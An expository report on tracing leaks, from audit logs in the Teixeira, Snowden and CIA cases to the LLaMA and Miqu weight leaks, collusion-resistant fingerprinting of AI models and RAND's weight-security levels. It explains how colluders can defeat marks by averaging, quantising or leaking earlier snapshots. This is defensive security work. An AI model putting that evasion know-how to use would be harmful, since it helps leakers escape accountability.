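On 17 April, four days after the arrest, an FBI agent saw the results of an audit of Teixeira's searches. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the results went back to 26 February 2022, more than 13 months before the arrest, and included hundreds of searches, many about the war in Ukraine. Other records showed that he had opened hundreds of classified reports, although his job was to keep the computers working. The department later dated the start of his leaking to around January 2022, so the audit may have missed the beginning.

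His colleagues had noticed his behaviour without using the logs. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) lists four incidents between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. In September a colleague saw him viewing intelligence reports and writing on a sticky note. Supervisors told him to stop and wrote memos about his behaviour, but security officials were given only a much weaker account, after the last incident. Some colleagues feared that the officials would overreact, the same fear that discouraged people at Los Alamos from reporting lost disks.

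The Inspector General concluded that proper reporting could have shortened the leak by several months. The access logs would have made such a report much harder to dismiss. A security officer who checked them after the sticky-note incident, when Teixeira had not yet begun posting photographs, would have found more than six months of searches unrelated to computer maintenance. The check would not have shown what he printed, because the unit had no controls for monitoring print jobs.

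After Teixeira's arrest, the access records became important for assessing the damage, because someone had deleted the Discord server and investigators found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster at his home. The records showed which documents he had viewed and so might have passed on. He probably held some back, since he wrote in December 2022 that he had left out "a decent amount" of the material. Prosecutors argued that he was still dangerous and should stay in custody, citing the difference between what he had seen and what had appeared online. He was later sentenced to 15 years in prison.

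### When nobody knows what has gone

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, identified himself in June 2013, four days after newspapers began publishing stories based on documents he had taken. The agency therefore needed logs to establish what he had rather than to identify him.

The fullest public account of the Snowden case is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Atkinson's *Congressional Snowden Report* (2016) reproduces the redacted text. The committee harshly criticized Snowden and did not interview him. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) attacks the report's accuracy and notes that the committee dated his copying much earlier than he has admitted.

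The NSA logged much of what its staff did, but its Hawaii site lacked the software that other sites used to see which parts of the network people were visiting. An official quoted by NDTV said that investigators had spent "hundreds and hundreds of man-hours" reconstructing what Snowden took and still did not know all of it. By December 2013, investigators had concluded that they might never know (*New York Times*, Vermont Public, 2013).

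By 2016 the intelligence agencies estimated that Snowden had collected nearly 1.5 million documents. News organisations had published or mentioned fewer than 1,500 of them. The agencies divided the documents into three tiers, with the published documents in the first and those that forensic analysis suggested he would have collected along with them in the second. As of May 2016 they planned to assess the damage only from the published documents, but the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million in case a foreign government had them.

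Neither approach is satisfactory. The agencies might have ignored documents that Russia or China had already read, while the Defense Department must have reviewed many that no adversary had seen. A complete record of the files that left the network would have given both reviews a better starting point, although it could not have shown whom Snowden later gave the files to.

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen as little as 180 gigabytes or as much as 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The tools were on a software development network without user monitoring or thorough server logs. Staff shared administrator passwords, so better logs might still have led investigators to a group rather than a person. In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software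 developer, of the theft.

Without adequate logs, the task force had to infer what WikiLeaks held from what it published. WikiLeaks had released material from a store of source code, even though newer, easier-to-use versions of the tools were in a separate folder. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have that folder, partly because the folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to remove. This reasoning is sensible but assumes WikiLeaks wanted to publish the best material it had. A foreign intelligence service would have published nothing, and the task force admitted that in that case "we might still be unaware of the loss".

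### Why the warnings came from outside

In all four cases, the leak became known through a publisher or the press:

| Case | Start | Became known | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 9 May 2017, when she printed the report | 30 May 2017, when the outlet contacted the agency | 3 weeks |
| Teixeira | Early 2022 | 6 April 2023, when news reports appeared | 14 months |
| Snowden | 12 July 2012, according to the House committee | 5 June 2013, when the first article appeared | 11 months |
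| CIA tools | Spring 2016 | 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced it had them | 1 year |

Four famous leaks are a biased sample because successful prevention is less likely to become public. If a log alerts a security officer in time, there may be no leak and no court case. Even so, three of these agencies' failures lasted about a year, and the shortest delay depended on a news outlet asking for comment.

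An authorised user's copying can look normal. Snowden was a system administrator who had to move large amounts of data between servers, so his copying did not trigger the NSA's alerts for unusual traffic. According to the text that Atkinson reproduces, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive was unusually full and asked why. Snowden said he was downloading software updates, which was consistent with his job.

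Making the alerts more sensitive would produce more false alarms. If software checks 50,000 users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them each month, security staff will have 500 innocent people to investigate. Even if the software also flags the one real leaker, only 1 alert in 501 is correct. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms may soon stop taking alerts seriously.

Combining the alerts with other information narrows the search. If supervisors separately report concerns about 1 per cent of staff, and their errors are unrelated to those in the alerts, only about five innocent people will be on both lists. Teixeira would probably have been on both, since he had no work reason for his searches and his colleagues had complained about him, but nobody combined the two sources. Snowden would have been much harder to find this way because he had an explanation for both the alerts and the concerns.

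Logs can help prevent a leak if they prompt a response before the file leaves. The House committee argued that the NSA could have greatly reduced the amount Snowden took, or stopped him, with a few relatively simple changes, including automatically detecting bulk-downloading tools, disabling removable media on most workstations, and requiring two people for any transfer to such media. The Navy applied the same kind of two-person rule to its cipher keys after the Walker case. The committee was writing with hindsight, but these measures do not require anyone to guess a user's intentions from a log.

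Progress was slow even after 2013. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) audited how the NSA limited and monitored privileged users, who have special powers over its systems. The audit examined seven of 40 planned improvements and found that they "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing insider risk, according to C4ISRNET (2017). The NSA did not even have solid records of how many privileged users it had, as a commentator quoted by Schneier in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* pointed out, so it could not reliably monitor them all.

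Logs may still deter people from leaking. The CIA task force thought that monitoring could have deterred the theft of the hacking tools, but it offered no evidence. Winner and Teixeira both used monitored work computers, and Teixeira had signed an agreement that disclosed the monitoring. Their cases show that monitoring does not deter everyone, but they don't show how many others it has deterred.

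### Monitoring rules and staff privacy

The basic US requirement dates from November 2012, when President Obama issued minimum standards for programmes to detect insider threats. Agencies must be able to monitor user activity on all their classified networks and must limit who can see the results. Cleared staff must sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring, and network banners remind them of it. A 2014 directive on national security systems also requires agencies to be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, keep copies of the files people handle, and link all of this to a particular user.

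Congress wanted the 2012 standards fully in force on the main intelligence agencies' most sensitive networks by 1 October 2014. That deadline probably applied to the network from which the CIA lost its tools, but the network still had no user monitoring in 2016. The task force nevertheless found that it met all of the CIA's own requirements. The CIA blamed the delay in extending monitoring to such systems on decisions about resources and "cultural resistance".

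Some of that resistance may have been about privacy. The agreement Teixeira signed in July 2021 says that the government routinely intercepts communications on its systems and may inspect or seize stored data at any time. It makes only a limited exception for privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy. The government may still capture those messages, but it may not use their privileged content to investigate the employee for misconduct.

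Many people would consider such monitoring a fair condition of access to Top Secret information, especially on a network meant only for work. The harm is greater when monitoring includes personal messages. An employee might avoid contacting a doctor, a union or a journalist about something lawful, for fear of looking suspicious if a document later leaked. Winner's podcast request shows how an ordinary message can become evidence.

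Agencies could reduce this harm without giving up the most useful records. Logs of what people opened, searched for, printed and copied to removable media would have covered most of what investigators needed in these cases, without recording every keystroke. Broader monitoring might still be justified for someone under suspicion or an administrator with unusual powers. With either level of monitoring, the agency should require a reason for looking at a person's records and log each search of them. The log itself would also be valuable to a spy, because a list of everything each employee reads shows where the secrets are.

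## Leaked model weights and individually marked copies

An access log covers only an organisation's own systems, so when an AI developer sends a model's weights to someone outside, its log records the download but nothing that happens to the file afterwards. A developer whose weights later appear on a public website has the best chance of finding the source if it gave each recipient a slightly different copy.

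Two leaks of language models tested this idea by accident. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA spread from a group of approved researchers to the public. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral also leaked, and it became known as Miqu. In both cases the leaker had apparently received the weights through an authorised release, so neither leak was the kind of theft that the *International AI Safety Report* looked for.

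### The download link in the LLaMA files

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models for research, in February 2023. It granted access case by case to academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society, under a licence that barred commercial use, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Applicants filled in a form, and Meta emailed approved applicants a signed download link to paste into a script, according to the instructions in the models' code repository, *LLaMA*.

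On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to the models on the message board 4chan, and it spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file also share it, so there was no central copy that a company could ask someone to delete.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts online as shawwn, gave a first-hand account in an interview three days later. Presser began downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files as they arrived. One contained a working download link, which Meta had apparently sent to the leaker and the leaker had accidentally left in the torrent. Presser used it to download the models directly from Meta, then publicized the link. Meta shut it off within two hours.

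That link was the best public evidence of who had leaked the models. Presser expected that Meta had a list of every link it had sent and could look for the matching one. This was a guess, but a reasonable one, because a company that sends each person a separate link has little reason not to keep a list. In its statement to Vice, Meta did not deny the leak or name anyone. It said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

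The link marked the delivery rather than the weights, so the leaker could have removed it by deleting one small file. It also identified an approved applicant who may not have been the leaker, since the applicant might have forwarded the email or lost control of the account. There is no sign that the weights differed between recipients. Presser found that the files from the link matched those in the torrent, but both sets had come through the same applicant, so the comparison could not have revealed a difference between recipients.

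Knowing the source would not have helped Meta get the models back. The full set was 235 billion bytes, according to notes that shawwn wrote at the time, small enough to download from Meta's server in 98 minutes. After Meta shut off the link, Presser needed about 90 minutes to copy everything to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, a contractor asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove Presser's repository. GitHub applied the request to the repository and all of other users' copies of it, 403 in total. But the repository held a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves, and GitHub had no control over the torrent.

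In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to track the model's distribution, in a letter on the U.S. Senate (2023) website. They called the leak predictable, and simple arithmetic supports them if the group was large. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent. With 1,000 recipients it is

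1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63 per cent.

A marked copy might lower each recipient's chance of leaking, but with so many recipients the developer should still expect a leak.

### Miqu and its watermark

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. VentureBeat reported that users noticed it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and that some guessed the name was short for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

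Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. He described the leaked copy as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers.

Mensch's statement did not say that Mistral used the watermark to identify the customer, though that is an obvious explanation. With only a few customers, the company may have known which of them had that version, or the customer may have admitted the leak. The word "watermarked" is also ambiguous. It could mean that every copy carried the same mark, which could show that the model was Mistral's but not who had leaked it, or that each customer's copy carried a different mark, which could identify the customer. Even then, finding one employee would still have required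 the customer's own records or a confession.

Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution". He did not demand that Hugging Face take the files down. In the discussion that followed, Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, one user wrote that people had already converted the model back to 16-bit precision several times. Nobody checked the comment, but if it was right, a takedown would have removed only one of several versions. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and the company had better ones.

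Another user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Someone replied that Mistral had itself given its partners a quantised version, which fits Mensch's description. Still, quantising could erase a watermark made of small changes to the weights, because it rounds the weights to fewer bits.

Marking would not have helped with a later incident at Anthropic, a US developer. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to its unreleased model Mythos, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed where the model was from information that another group had leaked, and they used it where it was running without copying its weights. With no leaked copy to check for a mark, investigators have to rely on access logs.

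### Serial numbers and recipients who cooperate

The film industry used marked copies long before AI developers did. During the awards season, studios send voters advance copies of films, called screeners. In early 2004, investigators used marks in pirated films to trace them to Carmine Caridi, an actor who had been sending his screeners to a friend. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences expelled him. This was an easy case for marking because the studios had a list of recipients, the pirated films were public and Caridi had not combined his copies with anyone else's.

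The simplest mark is a hidden serial number. A ministry could choose several places in a report where two wordings are equally good, such as "begin" and "start", and treat one wording as 0 and the other as 1. Each place holds one bit, and telling *n* recipients apart takes about log₂(*n*) bits. The CIA's 370 copies of the KH-11 manual would have needed nine bits, since eight give only 256 combinations and nine give 512.

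A serial number fails if recipients compare their copies. Suppose the marks have four bits, and copy 5 carries 0101 while copy 6 carries 0110. The two holders see that their reports differ in the last two places, so they know those places are marked. By choosing either wording in each place, they can produce 0100 or 0111, the marks of copies 4 and 7, and the ministry would then accuse an innocent person.

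The holders of copies 5 and 6 cannot see the first two marks, because their reports are the same there. The 1998 work on collusion by the computer scientists Dan Boneh and James Shaw is based on the assumption that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ, so any mark they all share will survive in the leaked copy. This is now known as the marking assumption.

Even under that assumption, no two-version code can identify a colluder with certainty. Suppose three people receive copies, and the leaked report always uses the wording that at least two of them received. Any two of the three could have produced it. Where their copies agree, they share the majority wording, and where their copies differ, one of them has the majority wording and they could have chosen it. The investigator cannot tell which pair is guilty, and no recipient belongs to all three possible pairs. Designers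 of tracing schemes therefore have to accept some risk of a false accusation, and they try to make it very small.

### The Tardos code

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that keeps the risk small with marks that are nearly as short as possible. For each place, the distributor secretly chooses how common each version will be, usually making one rare, and then picks every recipient's version at random with those probabilities. After a leak, an investigator scores each recipient by comparing their copy with the leaked one.

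A later form of the scoring appears in work by Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, a method for marking AI models. Let *p* be the probability that a recipient was given the version found in the leaked copy. For each place,

- a recipient who has that version gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points;
- a recipient who has a different one loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points.

If the leaked copy contains a version that only a tenth of recipients have, each of them gains √(0.9/0.1) = 3 points and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's average change is zero:

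0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.

Chance moves an innocent recipient's score up or down by roughly √*m* over *m* places. The colluders' scores rise steadily because everything in the leaked copy came from one of them, but this increase is split among *c* colluders, so their average score grows only in proportion to *m*/*c*. Distinguishing them from innocent recipients requires *m*/*c* to be several times as large as √*m*, so *m* has to grow with the square of *c*.

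Tardos's original length, for *c* colluders and a probability ε of accusing any given innocent recipient, is about

*m* = 100 × *c*² × ln(1/ε).

For three colluders and a risk of one in a million,

100 × 9 × 13.8 ≈ 12,400 bits.

A plain serial number for a million recipients needs only 20 bits. The risk of a false accusation, ε, also applies to each innocent recipient separately, so with 1,000 recipients and an ε of one in a million, the chance of accusing at least one innocent person could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Lowering that overall chance to one in a million would require an ε of one in a billion, and the mark would grow to about 18,700 bits.

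Later researchers reduced the constant of 100 several-fold, but the code's length still grows with the square of the number of colluders, so protection against six takes four times as many bits as protection against three. The code is also only guaranteed to identify one of the colluders. A 40-page report does not have 12,400 places where a writer could change the wording without anyone noticing, but a two-hour film has 172,800 frames and a large AI model has trillions of weights.

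### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

A developer can mark a model in two main ways. The first is to make small changes to the weights. These can hold a long mark, but the developer needs the leaked file to read it. The second is to train each copy to give unusual answers to certain secret prompts. The developer can then test any service that seems to be running the model by sending it those prompts, without seeing the file. This helps when a company runs a leaked model behind a chat service, since it has no reason to publish the weights.

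Some marks identify a model's owner but not the individual copy. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 ordinary news texts and then tested whether the models had memorised them. The test recognised 97 to 100 per cent of the planted texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A developer could use this test to show that a rival was running its model, but not to show which copy had leaked if all the copies had been trained on the same texts.

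For marks in the weights, the number of possible users can be very large. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a 0.007 per cent chance of extracting the wrong user's mark in a scheme with 100,000 users. The importance of that figure depends on what it covers. If it applies to each comparison, checking one leaked model against every user would produce about seven false matches:

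100,000 × 0.00007 = 7.

If it applies to the whole search, fewer than 1 search in 10,000 would give a wrong result. A developer would have to establish whether it does before accusing anyone.

The researchers also tested the marks after cutting the weights from 16 bits to 8 and 4, the change Miqu's users were asking about, and after fine-tuning (further training) on up to 100,000 examples.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) covers models built from many sub-networks, only some of which run for each word. In its collusion tests, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 licensees each hold a unique copy, and attackers average the weights of their copies. According to the paper, owners should use more marking components as the number of licensees grows.

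Its fine-tuning results show that an attack on the mark does not always damage the model. Ordinary fine-tuning changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between −32.1 and +7.7 per cent. Where perplexity fell, the attacker ended up with a model that predicted text better than the one they started with.

### 24,576 secret prompts in one model

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed results for secret prompts in a language model. Its experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Each secret prompt looked like ordinary English, because a service could easily filter out a string of random words.

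The main advance was in how the answers were chosen. Earlier methods paired each prompt with a random word, and the model had to change so much to learn these pairs that its general performance suffered after about 256 of them. Nasery and colleagues instead took the model's own list of likely next words, skipped those that together made up the top 80 per cent of the probability, and picked one of the next three. The resulting answers were sensible but uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4 per cent under the original model. With this method they added 24,576 prompts without a significant drop in performance on standard tests.

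Many of the marks survived fine-tuning on a public set of instructions. With 1,024 prompts in the model, 77 per cent still worked after fine-tuning, compared with 9 per cent for English prompts with random answers. With 8,192 prompts, more than 60 per cent still worked. As the developer adds prompts, the percentage that survives falls, but the total number that survive rises.

A developer can tolerate these losses because it does not need every prompt to work. Nasery and colleagues derive a limit on the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model. If the developer tests *M* prompts, each with an answer drawn from *k* candidates, and makes a claim when more than *m* answers match, the chance is at most

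exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²).

With 100 prompts, three candidates and a threshold of 60 matches, this comes to about 1 in 1.5 million. The developer can also use each prompt only a limited number of times, because after showing a prompt to a court or a suspect, it has to assume that everyone knows the prompt and that services will block it.

To make copies traceable, the researchers assigned each of 2,048 prompts to a random 24.3 per cent of 2,048 copies. Each copy therefore has about 498 prompts, and any two copies share about 121. If one recipient leaks a copy, the developer will find that about 498 prompts work on it, and only that recipient's list will match all of them.

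Three colluders can suppress every answer on which their copies disagree. They will still share about 29 prompts, since

2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29.

Each colluder has all 29, while an innocent recipient has about seven on average. This gap is wide enough to identify a colluder. In the experiments, the detection rate was close to perfect with more than 2,048 prompts, even against the most effective strategy the researchers could derive for three colluders.

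The number of prompts required for the researchers' guarantee grows with 2^*K* × *K*^(*K*+1) for *K* colluders, so going from three to five raises it by a factor of about 770. They think large groups are unlikely because running five copies for every question costs five times as much as running one. That reasoning doesn't apply if the colluders merge their copies into a single model, which costs no more to run than one copy. The researchers also left the combination of fine-tuning and collusion for future work, although a serious leaker would probably try both.

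### When copies are averaged

Merging two models by averaging their weights can produce an answer that neither copy would have given, whereas two people combining reports choose between the wordings in their copies, such as "begin" or "start". When a merged model does this, the marking assumption fails, and the Tardos code is no longer guaranteed to find a colluder.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues measured how often this happens in image classifiers, which are much smaller and simpler than language models. They studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. In the experiments, 20 to 60 simulated organisations each had a marked copy. Each copy's mark was the labels it gave to a set of test images, usually 250, and a Tardos code determined which labels each copy learned.

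With ordinary training, the marks identified a single leaker but failed when two organisations averaged their copies. The researchers then added simulated mergers to the training, so that the average of any two copies would tend to give a label belonging to one of them. At the end of this training, the method never missed two colluders in 100 trials on either of two main test set-ups. Against five colluders, it missed none on one set-up and 54 per cent on the other.

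These tests needed 250 images, far fewer than the 12,400 places in the calculation above. This is partly because each image had 10 or 100 possible labels instead of two, and a match on a rare label is strong evidence. The missed-leak rates were also measured against particular attacks, whereas Tardos's code length holds for any attack that obeys the marking assumption.

An organisation could escape more easily by leaking an earlier version of the model. The figures below are for the set-up with 100 labels, when investigators used the final set of test images:

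| Training round of the leaked copy | Accuracy of the model | Leaks missed, 2 colluders | Leaks missed, 5 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 69.7% | 0% | 11% |
| 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

The version from round 250 was almost as accurate as the final one, but two colluders who leaked it would usually have escaped detection. If the investigators had kept and used the test images from round 250, they would have missed only 8 per cent of pairs, but 82 per cent of groups of five. A developer that shares several versions of a model therefore needs to keep the matching test material for each.

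Fine-tuning the merged model and deleting some of its weights made detection harder, but the method still usually found a colluder in groups of up to three in one set-up and up to four in the other.

The test produced no false accusations at the intended risk of one in a million, but so few trials were unlikely to reveal a risk that small. The researchers therefore also ran it with a deliberately loose limit of 10 per cent. It then identified the wrong organisation in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, and matched 8.4 per cent of 250 unrelated models to an organisation. Both figures are below the limit, which suggests that the theory holds reasonably well even though the training may violate one of its assumptions.

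Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, took a different approach for models that generate pictures, putting the user's mark in every picture. Their software read the mark with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy. To deal with collusion, they rearranged part of the inside of each copy, which leaves its pictures unchanged but makes it incompatible with other copies. When two users averaged their copies of Stable Diffusion v2, a public model, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures rose from 23 to 79.

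This makes a merged copy nearly useless, which may be better than tracing it. However, it does not identify the people who tried to merge copies, and a developer would learn nothing from their failure unless those people published the result.

### Leaks that a mark can trace

Marking works best when a developer gives weights to a few named organisations and the leaked model later appears in public. A developer of closed models might have a dozen outside partners, such as cloud companies and government testers, and four bits are enough to number their copies. Two partners would have to conspire to defeat the mark, and each would risk losing its contract and reputation. The long codes matter more for releases like LLaMA's, where one person might obtain several copies by applying under different names.

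A correct match can still point to an innocent recipient. The error rates in these experiments cover accidental matches, not theft of a recipient's copy. If a thief broke into a partner's servers and posted the weights, the mark would correctly identify the partner. Investigators would then need the partner's access logs to find out what happened, just as Mistral presumably needed its customer's help to find the employee.

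An insider at the developer who has the list of secret prompts and an unmarked model could also frame any recipient by making a copy that appears to be theirs. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a central organiser that nobody can corrupt. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the list of marks away from the people who can read the weights, and by giving an outsider a hash of the list before it sends out any copies.

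Whether marks deter leaks depends on who is considering a leak. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues write that researchers in this field often treat a 50 per cent chance of detection as sufficient, and that colluders cannot measure their own chance of being caught. A scientist with a career to protect might well find those odds too risky. A foreign intelligence service probably wouldn't care, because it could run the model on its own computers for years without letting outsiders prompt it.

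Marks are also little use if someone steals the developer's own master copy. Training produces an unmarked model, and the developer adds a different mark to each copy it sends out, so an employee who takes the original gets a model with no recipient's mark. If that model appears online, the developer can rule out its partners, assuming they haven't removed their marks, but can't tell which of its own staff took it.

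The developer could also mark its internal copies, so that the files on its six servers all differ. When taking inventory, it would then have to check each file against its own hash instead of confirming that all six are identical. A leaked copy would point to one server, which might narrow the search from everyone with access to the model to everyone with access to that server. To trace the leak to a person, the developer would need to know who had read or decrypted the file there.

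## A register of weight copies inside an AI developer

A developer can find out who decrypted a file on its servers only if it knows the file is there. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, shows how easily a company can lose track of such files. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and on public cases to list 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover.

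One of the 38 attacks RAND lists is to find a copy that is less secure than the main one. A researcher might make a temporary copy and forget about it, or training software might leave old snapshots on a machine that the security team doesn't know about. RAND's examples involve other kinds of data. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and thieves stole a laptop on which a US government employee kept records of 17.5 million veterans and service members.

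The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that this was likely to become less common.

### Copies in RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five levels of security by the attackers that each should usually stop. A developer at any level also has to meet the requirements of those below it. The measures that concern copies are spread across all five:

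| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures on copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Log which account opened the weights, and when |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep weights only on servers; keep keys in a key management system; prevent stray copies or search for them regularly |
| 3 | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees and industrial spies | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places; approve and record each full copy; let at most 20 people make copies |
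| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Keep weights on isolated systems with hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network or in specialised tamperproof devices |

At Level 2, RAND calls it critical to move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. But RAND also accepts that researchers may have untracked copies on other servers at this level, as long as those copies meet the same rules. The company then has to search its network for copies that don't. Without a list to compare the results with, this search can find forgotten copies but can't detect missing ones. Level 2 also doesn't cover threats from insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that stage.

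Level 3 comes closest to per-copy accounting. Before staff can copy the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, several people must approve the specific request, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the company records the copying. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar rule in the 1950s that nobody could copy a Top Secret report without permission from a named official.

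The levels are based on expert judgement rather than measurement. RAND's experts largely agreed on Levels 1 and 2, argued about the details of Level 3, and disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought Level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The advice to centralise and search for copies therefore has broader support than the more elaborate measures.

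In 2024, RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve Level 5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can now use proven technology to build Level 5 sites for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). Designers would divide each site into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that built one would still have to protect the copies in its training and research systems.

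Besides weights, a developer might also lose algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, estimates that between 2012 and 2023 such advances halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Nobody can keep a complete register of these insights, because one insight may be in source code, chat messages and the minds of dozens of researchers, any of whom can pass it on in a brief conversation.

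Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend labelling, tracking and watermarking documents that record sensitive insights, starting at the third of their five levels. This would restore some of the controls that the US government dropped for most classified paper in the 1990s. Weights are much better suited to tracking because a developer can confine them to files on known servers.

### How one model becomes hundreds of files

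Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Kimi K3 at 16 bits per parameter. The run lasts 90 days, and the software saves a snapshot every six hours so that a hardware failure doesn't waste months of work:

90 × 4 = 360 snapshots.

The weights in each snapshot take up 5.6 terabytes, so keeping them all would require about 2,000 terabytes. The developer would probably delete most snapshots within days, but it might keep a few dozen from the last weeks of training, which could be nearly as capable as the finished model.

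The developer then makes copies and variants of the finished model. Engineers back it up in another region and compress it to 4 bits per parameter. Other teams fine-tune it for programming or for a particular customer. Safety testers may need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so they can measure what the model can do. That version might be the most harmful one to lose, because a thief wouldn't have to remove the safeguards.

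Cloud companies that host the model keep copies in their own data centres, and their storage systems may duplicate files automatically. A contract can limit where these copies go. Under OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the US Defense Department, its models can run on classified networks, but only in the cloud and not on equipment such as autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, which cites Axios. OpenAI negotiated this restriction as a safeguard on how the military uses the models, but it also keeps the weights in data centres and off devices that soldiers could lose or an enemy could capture.

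### What counts as a copy

A practical test is whether someone who obtained the item could run the model, or something nearly as capable, without much more work. On that test, a developer might sort its files like this:

| Item | Count it as a copy? | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup or late training snapshot | Yes | Its own entry |
| Compressed or fine-tuned version | Yes | Its own entry, linked to the original |
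| Encrypted file whose key is elsewhere | Yes, marked as locked | Its own entry, with the key's number |
| Model loaded into a server's memory | Yes, while it is there | Under the server's entry |
| Fragment with a quarter of the weights | Yes | Its own entry, or as part of a complete set |
| Fragment with 1 per cent of the weights | Not by itself | Added to other fragments in the same place |
| Small file of fine-tuning changes | No, because it needs the original model | A separate list if it is sensitive |
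| Model that someone trained on the original's answers | No | A new model with its own entry |

A thief who takes an encrypted file without its key can't use it, but can keep it and try to steal the key later. Encrypted files therefore need entries in the register, although losing one is less urgent than losing a readable file.

Fragments are harder to classify. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so a server with eight chips may hold an eighth of the weights on each. The developer should count the eight parts as one copy. But a thief may not need all eight. RAND noted that in models built from many sub-networks, a quarter of the weights might still provide dangerous capabilities. It doubted that 1 per cent would be useful, but warned that this could change. For setting limits on outgoing data, RAND advised assuming that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their size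 in memory. A developer could also use a tenth as its threshold for counting a fragment, and add up smaller pieces so that nobody could avoid the threshold by taking them one at a time.

The copy in a server's memory is the most exposed, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. It also disappears when the server shuts down. Recording every such copy would fill the register with entries that are out of date within hours, so it makes more sense to record the server instead.

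RAND's list of 38 attacks includes distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The new model may behave much like the original, but its weights are different and no file has left the developer. Developers can notice this kind of theft only by monitoring the questions that users send.

### Hashes, lineage and keys

The register first has to identify each version of the model. The developer can use a hash of the weights or, if they fill hundreds of files, hash each file and then hash the list of results. Changing one number in the weights produces a completely different hash, so the hash of the 4-bit version doesn't show that it was made from the 16-bit one. The entry therefore has to record the version's lineage, meaning the hash of the model it came from and what staff did to that model to produce it. If thieves take one version, the developer can then look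 up closely related versions and warn the people who run them.

If staff encrypt two copies of the same model with different keys, the encrypted files have different hashes and look unrelated. If the register also contains the hash of each encrypted file, staff can check that the file is intact without decrypting it.

An entry for one stored copy might read:

- **Version:** hash of the weights, and hash of the parent model
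- **Change from parent:** compressed from 16 to 4 bits on 12 March
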